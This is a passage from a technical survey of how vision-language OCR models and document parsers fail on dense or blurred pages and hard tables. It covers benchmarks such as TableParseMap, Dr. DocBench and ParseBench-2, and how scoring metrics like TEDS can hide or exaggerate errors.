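| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 782 | 1,770 | 2.3× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 998 | 2,369 | 2.4× |

Both models reached their limit at about two-fold compression, while DeepSeek-OCR still did well at ten-fold. DeepSeek trained its model for this job, which probably explains part of the gap. The tasks also differ, since a model can use the surrounding words to reconstruct ordinary text but not to guess a hidden number. The token counts for GPT-4.1-mini come from OpenAI's interface, so they may not match the number of vectors inside the model.

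### Filling in likely text

The Bayesian account of shift ciphers also applies to blurred pages. When the characters are unclear, many readings fit the image about equally well, and the model favours whichever is most common in ordinary language.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy depends on predictable text. When they replaced the words on each page with random strings of letters, precision fell from 88.0% to 19.8% with 64 vision tokens and from 97.9% to 61.7% with 256. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional OCR system, lost only 4.9 points and still scored 89.5%, so the letters were legible.

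The missing help from language explains only part of DeepSeek-OCR's drop, because random strings also take more text tokens to write out. But language matters most when vision tokens are scarce, which fits the Bayesian account. *MonkeyOCRv2* tries to reduce this dependence on language by training image encoders to produce tokens that can be used to redraw the page as well as transcribe it, because training on transcription alone may discard fine visual detail.

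Guessing from context is often useful. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) trained a model to use context on blurred signs and labels, and it beat much larger models on text no more than 20 pixels high. But guessing is also dangerous, because a wrong guess looks as fluent as a right one.

Models also replace text they could have read. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) made 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean and changed about 5% of the characters on each. They shuffled the letters inside words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or replaced whole words with random letters. The pages were sharp, and a correct transcript had to keep every altered spelling.

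The table shows what six of the 15 systems did with shuffled English words. The last column multiplies the other two, so it is only an estimate:

| System | Shuffled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Shuffled words silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | about 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | about 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | about 1.2% |
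| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | about 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract (traditional OCR) | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues sometimes describe the middle figures as shares of all altered words, but that would contradict the much lower error rates in the first column. The models therefore rarely made silent corrections on these clear pages, and Gemini 3 Flash made none.

When asked to read only one highlighted word, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of shuffled words, 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters and none of the words made of random letters. It restored shorter shuffled words more often, with rates of 8 to 10% for words of four to six letters, 3% for seven letters and zero for eight or more.

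Shuffling some words on a page also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words from 0.4% to 2.9%. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate on those words barely changed.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found the same difference between types of system in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters in the text, all five vision-language models strayed further from what was printed than either traditional OCR system did.

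### Invented names in a historical archive

In an archive, this kind of error can change the record of who did what. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 OCR systems on 175 pages from the time of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most of the documents were typewritten, and the scans came from damaged microfilm. CER is the *character error rate*, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to correct the OCR output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text.

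Vision-language models had the lowest median error rates. Qwen 3.6, with reasoning turned on, had a median of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system. But Qwen's mean was 11.17%, slightly worse than DocTR's 10.23%, because Qwen read at least half the pages very well but failed badly on some of the others.

Long rows of dots, which also appear in many printed tables, could send a model into an obvious loop of repeated output. Other failures were harder to notice. Models added people to lists of names and replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the scan was clearly legible. These changes hardly affect the character error rate, because most of the page is still correct.

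The prompt told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent anything. Given a patch with no recoverable text, most still wrote plausible words, and different models wrote different ones. Gardella and colleagues describe examples of these errors but don't count them, so the study shows that such errors occur alongside low error rates, but not how often they occur.

### Why figures are more exposed than words

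If the fourth letter of "Tot?l" is too blurred to read, a model can still work out that it is an *a*, but if the second digit of "4?7.50" is blurred, any of the ten digits could fit. Neighbouring words can also help a model recover a blurred word, but they rarely help with a blurred digit.

Suppose a blurred image makes the wrong reading of a character twice as likely as the right one. For a letter, the surrounding word might favour the right reading by 1,000 to 1, which easily outweighs the blur. For a digit, the context may favour neither reading, so the model would choose the wrong one.

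This is an inference, because none of these studies compared blurred words with blurred digits in the same tables. Liang and colleagues used random letters, and Lee and colleagues left numbers out of the words they altered. *Text or Pixels?* used a hidden number but had no matching test with a hidden word.

The closest evidence comes from a smaller test in which Lee and colleagues had models find ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. The codes mix letters and digits and have no meaning that could help a reader. Five vision-language models that read the pages directly scored between 35% and 94% on F1, which penalizes both missed and false codes. When software first turned the pages into text and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then looked for the codes, most scores were above 90%. However, Claude is a much stronger model than the other five, so better reading may explain only part of the gain.

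*LinguDistill* (2026) gives examples of a different error with numbers. The researchers strengthened the language ability of a small vision-language model, and it then shortened some figures it had located correctly, returning 5 for 5.04 and 25 for 25.9. They suggest that it had learned from its teacher model to paraphrase.

A table sometimes provides context for its figures. A column of prices has a typical range, and a printed total can reveal a misread digit, as in the faint Treasury table from 1945. But using the total requires arithmetic, whereas a model can fill in a partly legible word such as "Total" just from its familiarity with English.

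Even a very low error rate can leave wrong amounts on a dense page. If a model reads each digit correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about one in 200 five-digit amounts wrong. Whether an error matters depends on which digit is wrong, and scoring rules differ greatly in how they account for that.

### Giving dense pages more tokens

The most direct remedy is to use more vision tokens. Wei and colleagues tested DeepSeek-OCR in six modes on OmniDocBench, a common benchmark for document parsing. The last two modes cut the page into tiles and add a view of the whole page. The scores are edit distances, so lower is better:

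| Vision tokens per page | English tables | Financial reports | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.422 | 0.207 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 0.079 | 0.744 |
| 256 | 0.163 | 0.027 | 0.645 |
| 400 | 0.152 | 0.022 | 0.353 |
| 795 on average, tiled | 0.134 | 0.289 | 0.122 |
| 1,853 on average, tiled with larger images | 0.147 | 0.034 | 0.099 |

Newspapers improved the most. They contain 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens per page, so even 400 vision tokens compressed them more than ten-fold. Tables improved quickly up to 256 tokens and only slightly after that, which suggests the remaining errors had other causes, such as misread structure.

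The 0.289 for financial reports is far from the values in the rows above and below it. It could be a misprint for 0.029 or a real failure of tiling, and the paper doesn't comment on it. A company should test tiling on its own documents before relying on it.

Enlarging the image was enough to reduce errors in another parser, dots.ocr. When software enlarged the pages to 200 dots per inch, the average number of tokens rose from 3,949 to 5,545, and the error on English tables fell from 0.166 to 0.099. Enlarging an image spreads each character over more patches but adds no detail, so only a better scan can recover a digit lost in the original scan. Splitting a large table into parts before parsing also gives each part more tokens.

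Adding an instruction takes less compute than adding tokens but solves less of the problem. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-4B to copy every word exactly as printed, the increase in its error rate from shuffling the words fell from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, but its error rate on normal pages rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Extra tokens cost money and take up memory, so researchers also look for ways to make better use of a limited number. Methods that discard tokens usually keep the most noticeable parts of an image or drop parts that look alike. Both rules are risky for tables, where a decimal point is tiny and the same digit in two cells stands for two separate facts.

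Huang, Zhang and Chen (*Carry the Fine Print*, 2026) designed a method for documents that avoids some of this loss. It estimates how much of the page is blank and shrinks the image only if the non-blank part won't fit the token budget. It then ranks the tokens, keeps the most useful ones and adds information from each discarded token, including its position, to the nearest kept tokens.

The parser OvisOCR2 scored 96.1 out of 100 on OmniDocBench with its usual number of tokens and 95.4 with half as many. Its score for tables fell from 94.8 to 94.1. When the researchers only lowered the resolution, it scored 94.8 overall. A version of the method that kept a quarter of the tokens and did not resize the image scored 87.4 overall and 86.9 on tables.

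Most of the gain at half the tokens seems to come from choosing the image size well. A simpler way of ranking tokens did as well on the same resized images, and passing on information from discarded tokens clearly helped only at a quarter of the tokens. How well the method works also varies by model. Qwen2.5-VL's score on a set of 384 pages fell from 76.2 to 62.3 with half the tokens.

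## Parsers that score above 93 and fail on hard tables: TableParseMap

By mid-2026, the best parsers copied tables almost perfectly on OmniDocBench. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a table score of 94.76 out of 100 for a parser from the Chinese company Baidu. MinerU2.5-Pro, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, scored 93.42. Yet MinerU's users kept complaining about tables. Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) reviewed these complaints in *From Diagnosis to Correction* and found frequent reports of missing content, duplicated output, misaligned rows and columns, and wrongly merged cells. Many of the complaints concerned large or borderless tables.

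These scores use TEDS, which treats a table as a tree, with rows as branches and cells as leaves. It counts the edits that would turn the parser's tree into the correct one:

TEDS = 100 × (1 − edits / size of the larger tree)

A table of 10 rows and 5 columns has 61 parts, counting the table itself, 10 rows and 50 cells. A parser that drops one row loses six of them and scores 90. A variant, TEDS-S, compares structure without the text in the cells.

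The benchmark's makers already knew it was too easy. In April 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (*MinerU2.5-Pro*, 2026) added 296 pages on which three parsers had disagreed, because the 1,355 older pages included almost none of that kind. The new pages make up only 18% of the total. In the same paper, MinerU2.5-Pro scores 82.70 on a private set of tables, far below its public result.

### How the test was built

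Xiao and colleagues published TableParseMap, a set of 916 difficult tables, in August 2026. To build it, they ran four parsers on tables from real documents: MinerU2.5-Pro, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, GLM-OCR and the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-397B. They compared the outputs with the images by eye, sorted the recurring mistakes into nine types and linked them to five kinds of difficult input. Annotators then transcribed each chosen table correctly by hand, and a second person checked it.

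Every table has exactly one label. For 278 of them, the label describes the input:

| Scenario | Tables | What makes the table difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit structure | 52 | Borders are missing or incomplete, so the reader has to infer rows and columns from spacing and meaning |
| Degraded image | 66 | Blur, low resolution, compression or distortion |
| Repetitive | 57 | Neighbouring rows, columns or blank areas look alike |
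| Irregular | 52 | Complex headers, nested parts or unusual merged cells |
| Large | 51 | Many rows or columns, or very dense content |

The annotators labelled the other 638 tables by the mistake that parsers made on them. Structural mistakes account for 307: misaligned content (54 tables), omissions (52), invented content (50), repeated content (46) and wrong merged cells (105). On the remaining 331, parsers got the structure right but made errors in formulas (154), special symbols (87), ordinary text (36) or line breaks (54). If text is missing because its cell is missing, the annotators count only the structural error.

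Each table has only one label, which prevents double counting but can leave slices incomplete. A large table that lost a row might be listed under omissions, so the 51 tables labelled "large" may not be all the large tables in the set.

### Different parsers, different weak slices

The table shows TEDS scores for eight parsers. The first column of scores comes from OmniDocBench v1.6 and the rest from TableParseMap:

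| Parser | OmniDocBench | All 916 | Implicit | Degraded | Repetitive | Irregular | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 93.42 | 85.03 | 78.12 | 84.92 | 86.57 | 82.26 | 86.67 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.76 | 81.86 | 71.68 | 84.79 | 81.86 | 78.90 | 82.56 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | – | 81.21 | 76.00 | 83.20 | 81.29 | 77.07 | 89.03 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.83 | 79.50 | 72.48 | 79.99 | 71.08 | 76.82 | 78.38 |
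| Qwen3.5-397B | – | 78.0 | 79.18 | 83.74 | 76.14 | 73.88 | 92.26 |
| Youtu-Parsing | 92.02 | 77.71 | 72.95 | 76.63 | 86.66 | 78.25 | 71.87 |
| Unlimited-OCR | – | 64.15 | 64.90 | 67.99 | 60.22 | 63.58 | 54.78 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 83.89 | 54.36 | 56.51 | 51.90 | 36.52 | 44.60 | 32.89 |

The overall figure for Qwen3.5-397B is the average of its category scores, weighted by the number of tables in each category. Xiao and colleagues report 80.78, which doesn't match those scores.

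Despite the users' complaints, large tables are the best scenario for both MinerU2.5-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, which scores 92.26 on them. DeepSeek-OCR-2 scores only 32.89. A competence cliff therefore depends on both the model and the format, and a warning such as "parsers fail on large tables" is of little use without the parser's name.

By the 10-point margin used earlier, implicit structure is a weak slice for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which scores 71.7 there and 82.5 on the rest of the set, but not for MinerU2.5-Pro, where the gap is about 7 points. These comparisons are rough, since one table falling from 90 to 0 would lower the average of a 51-table slice by 1.8 points. TEDS also measures errors relative to table size, so a score of 87 on a 1,000-cell table could still mean that more than 100 cells are wrong.

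The scores also don't show whether any of these drops is sudden. The "large" label covers tables that are long, wide or dense, and Xiao and colleagues don't report accuracy at different sizes. DeepSeek-OCR-2 might fail beyond a certain number of characters, as its predecessor did on dense pages of text, or it might get steadily worse.

A shortage of vision tokens is a plausible reason for DeepSeek-OCR 2's collapse. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) gives the model's limit as 1,120 vision tokens per page, while MinerU2.5-Pro can use up to 2,048 for one image. The DeepSeek model's TEDS-S on large tables is only 39.18, so most of the loss comes from missing or misplaced cells, not misread characters. But the model also does badly on every other kind of table in the set, including small ones with repetitive contents, so the token limit can't be the only cause.

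TableParseMap may also put DeepSeek-OCR-2 at a disadvantage by using images of single tables, because the model normally reads whole pages. When Wang and colleagues cropped the tables out of OmniDocBench, the model scored 79.27 on tables from the older pages and 75.07 on tables from the hard pages, compared with 83.89 on tables in full pages. Cropping might therefore lower its score by 5 or 6 points, but it wouldn't explain a drop of 50.

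Qwen3.5-397B has a severe weakness that the scenario scores don't show. On the 46 tables labelled for repeated content, it scored 35.45, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 83.20. A parser that gets stuck and writes a whole table three times has every correct cell in its output, but two thirds of its tree must be deleted to match the correct table, so it scores about 33. That would be consistent with the 35.45, though a mixture of perfectly parsed tables and complete failures could also produce that average.

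### Is the cause in the training data?

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to training data. They observed that parsers with different designs failed in similar ways on the same hard pages, and concluded that all of them had been trained on too few such pages. To test this, they kept the design of the earlier MinerU2.5 and changed only the data and the training. The table score on OmniDocBench rose from 87.88 to 93.42. Baidu's parser also improved without a new design, from 91.67 to 94.76, after its developers searched for the kinds of input on which the previous version was unstable, had few similar training examples or had been trained on wrong labels.

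These gains show that better training can recover much of the lost accuracy, but both teams also corrected labels and added reinforcement learning, so the gains don't establish that rarity alone caused the errors. Parsers may also share failures because some tables are simply harder to read. The failures are less alike than Wang and colleagues suggest. Youtu-Parsing beats GLM-OCR by more than 15 points on repetitive tables but loses to it on large ones, and a gap common to all the parsers' training data would not produce that pattern.

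Long tables are the clearest case of scarce data. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) note in *OCRia-1 Technical Report* that parsers often cut long tables short or lose rows, and that real examples are hard to find and label accurately. To train their parser, they generated synthetic tables that take 5,000 to 12,000 tokens to write out. Wang and colleagues had trained MinerU2.5-Pro on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so the longest of these tables would not have fitted. The limit on output length could cause a failure on such a table even if the model had read every cell correctly.

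### What the selection does to the scores

Xiao and colleagues chose the tables because parsers had failed on them, and they say that the scores don't estimate accuracy on an ordinary mix of tables. The drop from 93 to 85 therefore doesn't measure the difference between accuracy on a public benchmark and accuracy in real use.

Selecting tables this way lowers scores even when no table is harder than any other. Suppose that four parsers each fail at random on 10% of tables, scoring 60 on those and 100 on the rest, for an average of 96. If only the tables on which at least one parser failed are kept, 34% of them remain. Each parser failed on 29% of the remaining tables, so its average falls to 88.4. A similar fifth parser that wasn't used in the selection would still average 96.

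Real mistakes aren't random in this way, but the example shows why the four audited parsers may look worse than the others. Selection could also explain part of the strange gap between the two Qwen models, since only the larger one was in the audit and its repeated outputs may have affected which tables were included. DeepSeek-OCR-2 was not in the audit either, so selection is unlikely to explain its low scores.

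The choice of tables also affects the ranking. On TableParseMap, MinerU2.5-Pro leads PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 by about 3 points, but the Shanghai laboratory made both the test and MinerU2.5-Pro. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on 1,258 hard tables assembled by Baidu, where Baidu's own PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 91.71 and MinerU2.5-Pro scored 89.77. This could happen without any cheating, because a team will probably use the same idea of a hard table when it collects tables for training and for testing. Either lead is therefore a weak reason for a buyer to choose one parser over the other.

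Xiao and colleagues built a second test that depends less on the particular errors of any one parser. They ran the four audited parsers on 4,556 tables from six sources, including TableParseMap. They kept the tables on which at least two parsers scored below 90, then sampled from these across the sources to build the *Consensus-Hard Set* of 1,977 tables. The best parser, MinerU2.5-Pro, scored 70.92 on this set.

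PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 82.99 on the full pool and 67.50 on the Consensus-Hard Set, so it must have averaged about 95 on the 2,579 tables outside that set. The same parser can look excellent or poor depending on which tables a tester picks from the same collection.

### Repairing a parser's output without retraining it

Xiao and colleagues also tried to repair the failures with a method they call *Decompose–Enhance–Correct*, or DEC. The original parser stays as it is, and a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-397B in the main tests, directs the repair:

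1. In the Decompose step, the general model looks for safe places to split a large table, avoiding cuts through cells. The parser reads each piece separately, and software joins the results.
2. In the Enhance step, the general model can crop away the surroundings, sharpen the image, or shade headers and other regions to make the structure clearer. The parser then reads the altered image.
3. In the Correct step, the general model compares the original image with a picture of the parsed table, lists the differences and rewrites the output.

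Another Enhance tool, for repetitive tables, replaces a few cells with unique markers, has the parser read the table again and then restores the original contents. The markers give the parser landmarks, which it would need if it lost its place in a run of identical cells. The full method raised scores on repetitive tables by 2.7 to 6.8 points, but Xiao and colleagues don't report how much of that came from the markers.

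Two smaller models determine what to keep, and neither has access to the correct answer. The *visual-consistency gate* compares the original image with a picture of the parsed table to check whether the output needs repair. A ranking model scores each proposed change, and the system keeps the change only if it scores clearly higher than the current version.

DEC raised the scores of the three specialised parsers on TableParseMap by an average of 1.89 points, and by 5.66 points on large tables:

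| Parser | All 916 | With DEC | Large tables | With DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 85.03 | 86.19 | 86.67 | 92.69 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 81.86 | 83.76 | 82.56 | 87.58 |
| GLM-OCR | 79.50 | 82.11 | 78.38 | 84.32 |

Qwen3.5-397B scores 92.26 on large tables by itself, which makes the gain from DEC there less impressive. MinerU2.5-Pro with DEC scores only 0.43 points higher, and the other two parsers with DEC score lower. A company whose only problem is large tables could send them straight to Qwen3.5-397B.

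In the splitting experiment, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 82.6 on whole large tables, 82.0 when Xiao and colleagues cut them at fixed places, and 87.3 when the general model chose the cuts. The parser and the contents were the same, so reading too much at once caused much of the trouble. Smaller pieces get more vision tokens per character and need shorter outputs, and the experiment can't separate these two benefits.

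On the Consensus-Hard Set, the average gain was 1.57 points, which still left all three parsers below 73. For PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, 12.65% of tables scored lower after the repairs, and this rose to 29.34% when the system accepted every change without using the ranking model. Text that the parser already read well is particularly easy to spoil. On the tables labelled for text errors, MinerU2.5-Pro lost 0.24 points.

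The gate may be more useful than the repairs. Across the pool of 4,556 tables, it flagged 43% of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's outputs for repair. The flagged outputs had an average TEDS of 71.5, so the rest averaged about 92. Repairing only the flagged tables kept 97.5% of the gain from running DEC on every table and cut calls to the general model by about a third. A company could use the same signal to decide which tables a person should check.

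### Borderless tables and Dr. DocBench

Users also complained about borderless tables, and both MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 do worst on tables with implicit structure. A second benchmark complicates the seemingly obvious explanation that missing lines cause these failures. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,514 pages from books on 52 subjects for *DR.DOCBENCH*, released in June. They chose books on which three parsers disagreed, so the selection problem applies here too. They write that these parsers are separate from the models they evaluated, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a version of MinerU appear in both lists.

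The table gives TEDS scores by border style and by background:

| Model | Full lines | Borderless | Plain background | Coloured background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 54.0 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 77.1 | 60.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.1 | 77.0 | 63.7 | 29.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 43.9 | 75.9 | 62.4 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 74.9 | 62.3 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 39.8 | 55.1 | 49.1 | 26.3 |
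| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 26.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.1 | 21.4 | 40.1 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 32.0 | 15.2 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17.1 | 11.2 | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | 9.6 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 9.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 29.0 | 8.1 | 22.6 | 16.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that most models depend heavily on visible lines, but in their results eight of the 12 models did better on borderless tables. The two groups contain different tables, though, and the borderless ones may have had simpler contents. Every model did worse on tables with coloured backgrounds, but designers may use colour mostly in complicated tables, so colour may not be the cause. Only a test that removes the lines or the colour from the same table would isolate the effect.

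The two benchmarks also define "borderless" differently. Yang and colleagues label tables by their lines alone, while the implicit tables in TableParseMap also have spacing and alignment that can mislead. Parsers may find a neat borderless table with wide gaps between its columns easy to read, and may struggle only when the gaps are unclear too.

Kimi-K2.5's score fell from 49.1 on tables with full lines to 21.4 on borderless ones, at least partly because of the format of its answers rather than a failure to identify the columns. When Yang and colleagues examined one borderless table, they found that Kimi had not followed the instruction to write tables in HTML. Kimi received the pages in pairs, so it processed the same table twice. Once it produced a correct table in Markdown, and once it wrote plain text, which has no rows or columns for TEDS to compare.

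In the same example, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision, which had a low score of 8.1, failed for a reason unrelated to the missing borders. When the table was on the second of the two pages, the model wrote out material from the first page and missed the table. When the table was on the first page, it got all four rows right. One example can't explain an average, but this one suggests that anyone who finds a weak slice in a system that reads several pages at a time can easily check for this problem by sending the failed page again by itself.

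## How scoring rules hide or create a sharp drop: ParseBench-2

Most of the table scores above use TEDS, which barely changes when a number is wrong. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) explains that TEDS counts adding or removing a cell as one full edit, but counts a change to the text inside a cell as only the fraction of characters that differ. If a parser writes 1,250 as 1,350, one of the five characters is wrong, so the error counts as 0.2 of an edit. That lowers the score from 100 to 99.7 in a table of 10 rows and 5 columns, and to 99.98 in a table of 50 rows and 20 columns.

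The score drops only modestly even when every number is wrong. If one character in five were wrong in each of the larger table's 1,000 cells, the edits would add up to 200, and the table would still score about 81.

Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Beyond String Matching*, point out that turning 1.12 into 112 or −2.8 into 2.8 hardly changes the score, because only one character differs. Writing a Greek letter in LaTeX or marking up the header differently can lower the score a lot, even though it changes nothing for a reader. They had three people rate 518 parsed tables from 0 to 10. TEDS scores correlated at 0.68 with the average human rating, compared with 0.93 for scores from a language model judge. However, a language model had already marked possible differences for the human raters, which may have pulled their ratings towards the judge's.

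LlamaIndex, a company that sells parsing software, tried to fix the problem in the first ParseBench in April 2026. Zhang and colleagues designed a measure that treats each row as a record and matches each value to its column header, so a value under the wrong header counts as wrong. They averaged this measure with GriTS, an existing one that compares tables as grids, and called the result GTRM.

But GTRM still averages over cells. The follow-up, *ParseBench-2*, describes a 459-cell table that scores 98.7 on GTRM with ten wrong numbers. Stricter matching would lower the score only slightly, because ten errors are only 2.2% of the cells and a plain count of correct cells gives 97.8.

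### When only a perfect table counts

The opposite rule counts a table as right only if every cell is right. If a parser reads each cell correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole table of n cells right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per cell | 50 cells | 200 cells | 500 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 13.4% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 81.9% | 60.6% | 36.8% |
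| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

A parser with 99.9% accuracy per cell would read about 95% of 50-cell tables perfectly, but only 37% of 1,000-cell tables. A tester who compared only those two sizes could mistake the difference for a sharp loss of ability, even though the parser reads each cell equally well in both. The share of perfect tables also falls gradually as tables grow, for example from 36.8% at 1,000 cells to 35.0% at 1,050.

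Tables in common test sets are too small to reveal this effect. *Hierarchical Modeling Approach to Fast and Accurate Table Recognition* (2025) reports averages of about 40 and 73 cells per table for two standard evaluation sets. The same parser would get every cell right in 96% of 40-cell tables and 93% of 73-cell tables.

A tester can check for a real decline by calculating the accuracy per cell from the share of perfect tables. If 37% of 1,000-cell tables are perfect, the accuracy per cell is 0.37^(1/1000), or 99.9%, the same as on small tables. If only 5% are perfect, it is 99.7%, so the error rate per cell has tripled and the parser does read large tables less accurately.

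This check assumes independent errors, but real errors often come in groups. Suppose a parser averages one wrong cell per 1,000-cell table, but its errors always come 50 at a time, when a column shifts. Only about one table in 50 then contains an error, so 98% of tables are perfect at the same 99.9% accuracy per cell. Testers should therefore count wrong cells directly whenever they can.

The right scoring rule depends on how a company uses the table. The accuracy of a single cell matters to someone looking up one figure. But someone adding up all 1,000 figures needs every one to be correct, so a 63% chance of at least one error is a problem, even though the parser has not become worse at reading.

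### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about this effect in relation to *emergent abilities*, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* gives the example of addition, which GPT-3 could suddenly do at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

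In 2023, Schaeffer, Koyejo and Miranda argued that the jumps in language models' performance came mostly from the scoring. Communications of the ACM reports that 25 of the 29 metrics they examined showed no emergence, and that the other four were all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt. Schaeffer compares this to a basketball test that players pass by making 90% of their shots. If one player in 100 passes and the rest fall just short, the pass rate is 1%, although the average player makes about 88% of the shots.

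The last column of the table above has the same pattern. As accuracy per cell increases from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, the share of perfect 1,000-cell tables rises from almost zero to 37% and then 90%. A tester who counted only perfect tables might conclude that the parser had suddenly become able to read them.

But all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps were still there.

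A smooth curve can also be misleading. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724. The answer is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token, so a metric that counts token errors gives this useless answer nearly full credit, just as TEDS does for a table with a wrong amount.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar objection to the *Brier score*, which measures the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the correct answers (lower is better). On four-option questions, a model that always picks the same option with certainty scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a score could improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in ability.

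### Severity policies and test scenarios

Doulcet and colleagues took a different approach in November 2026. They first decided how much each kind of error should cost, then built scoring rules to match. They call the list of costs a *severity policy*:

| Level | Required drop in score | Examples for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | At least 10 points | A wrong digit, swapped column headers, missing rows |
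| Major | At least 5 points | A missing value, two rows merged into one |
| Minor | 1 to 25 points | An inserted empty row, removed thousands separators |
| Benign | None | Extra HTML markup, dashes in blank cells |

A wrong digit lowers the score more than a missing value does, because a reader can see the gap a missing value leaves, but nothing shows them that a digit is wrong.

ParseBench-2 uses *test scenarios* to check whether a metric follows the policy. Each scenario takes a page and its correct transcription, makes one change, and specifies how far the score should fall. For example, changing $4,200 to $4,700 on a form must lower the score by at least ten points, while moving the same field and value into a two-column table must not lower it at all. Because only one thing changes, the drop in score measures how the metric responds to that change alone.

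Coding agents then looked for scenarios where the metric missed its target and proposed code changes, which the researchers reviewed. One scenario changed 35 to 3.5 by inserting a decimal point. The metric had treated changes to numeric labels as rewording, so the penalty was too small. After the team corrected the rule, the number of tables that met the ten-point target rose from 25 to 44 of the 45 tested (56% to 98%).

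### The lower of two scores

The final score for a table is

S = min(m, c)

The *parsing score* m measures how much of the content the parser recovered. It treats each value together with its full row and column labels as one item, so a correct number under the wrong year doesn't count as a match. The *severity cap* c starts at 100 and falls with each error, however much of the page is correct:

c = 100 − 10 × critical − 5 × major − min(15, minor)

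These are adjusted counts. The first error at each level counts in full. In a table with N cells, each later error counts as min(1, 80/N), so later errors count for less in tables of more than 80 cells. Three or more errors of the same severity in one column count as a single error.

For the 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers, the adjusted count is 1 + 9 × 80/459 = 2.57, assuming no column has more than two wrong numbers. This caps the score at 74.3. The parsing score is about 97.8, so the final score equals the cap, compared with 98.7 on GTRM.

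The same effect appears on pages of text. On one page, Mistral's OCR system invented a table of percentages, while LlamaIndex's own parser, LlamaParse, transcribed the page correctly. The text metric from the first ParseBench gave both outputs 98.6. The new metric gives Mistral's output 58.7 and LlamaParse's 100.

Because the first critical error always costs ten points, this score also falls as tables get larger. The table below compares the rules for a parser with 99.9% accuracy per cell, independent errors and one wrong character in five in each wrong cell:

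| Scoring rule | 50 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| TEDS, average | 99.98 | 99.98 |
| ParseBench-2, average | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| Tables with no errors | 95.1% | 36.8% |

The ParseBench-2 score falls by about six points, although the parser reads each cell equally well in both tables. At 99% accuracy per cell, the score would fall from 95.0 to 82.8.

### Measuring whether a metric follows the policy

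The *policy-compliance summary*, or PCS, measures how often a metric misses its targets. If v is the share of scenarios at each level where the score moves by the wrong amount, then

PCS = 100 × [1 − (0.5 v_critical + 0.3 v_major + 0.2 v_minor + v_benign)]

Benign changes count as much as all the errors together. A metric that always gave 100 would score zero because it would miss every error. One that took off 15 points for any difference would also score zero, because it would meet every error target but fail on every benign change.

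On tables, the ParseBench-2 metric has a PCS of 87.8, but it would score only 50.0 without the cap. The best rival, T-LAG, which compares the relations between neighbouring cells, scored 58.2. GTRM scored −9.7 and wrongly penalised 80% of the benign changes.

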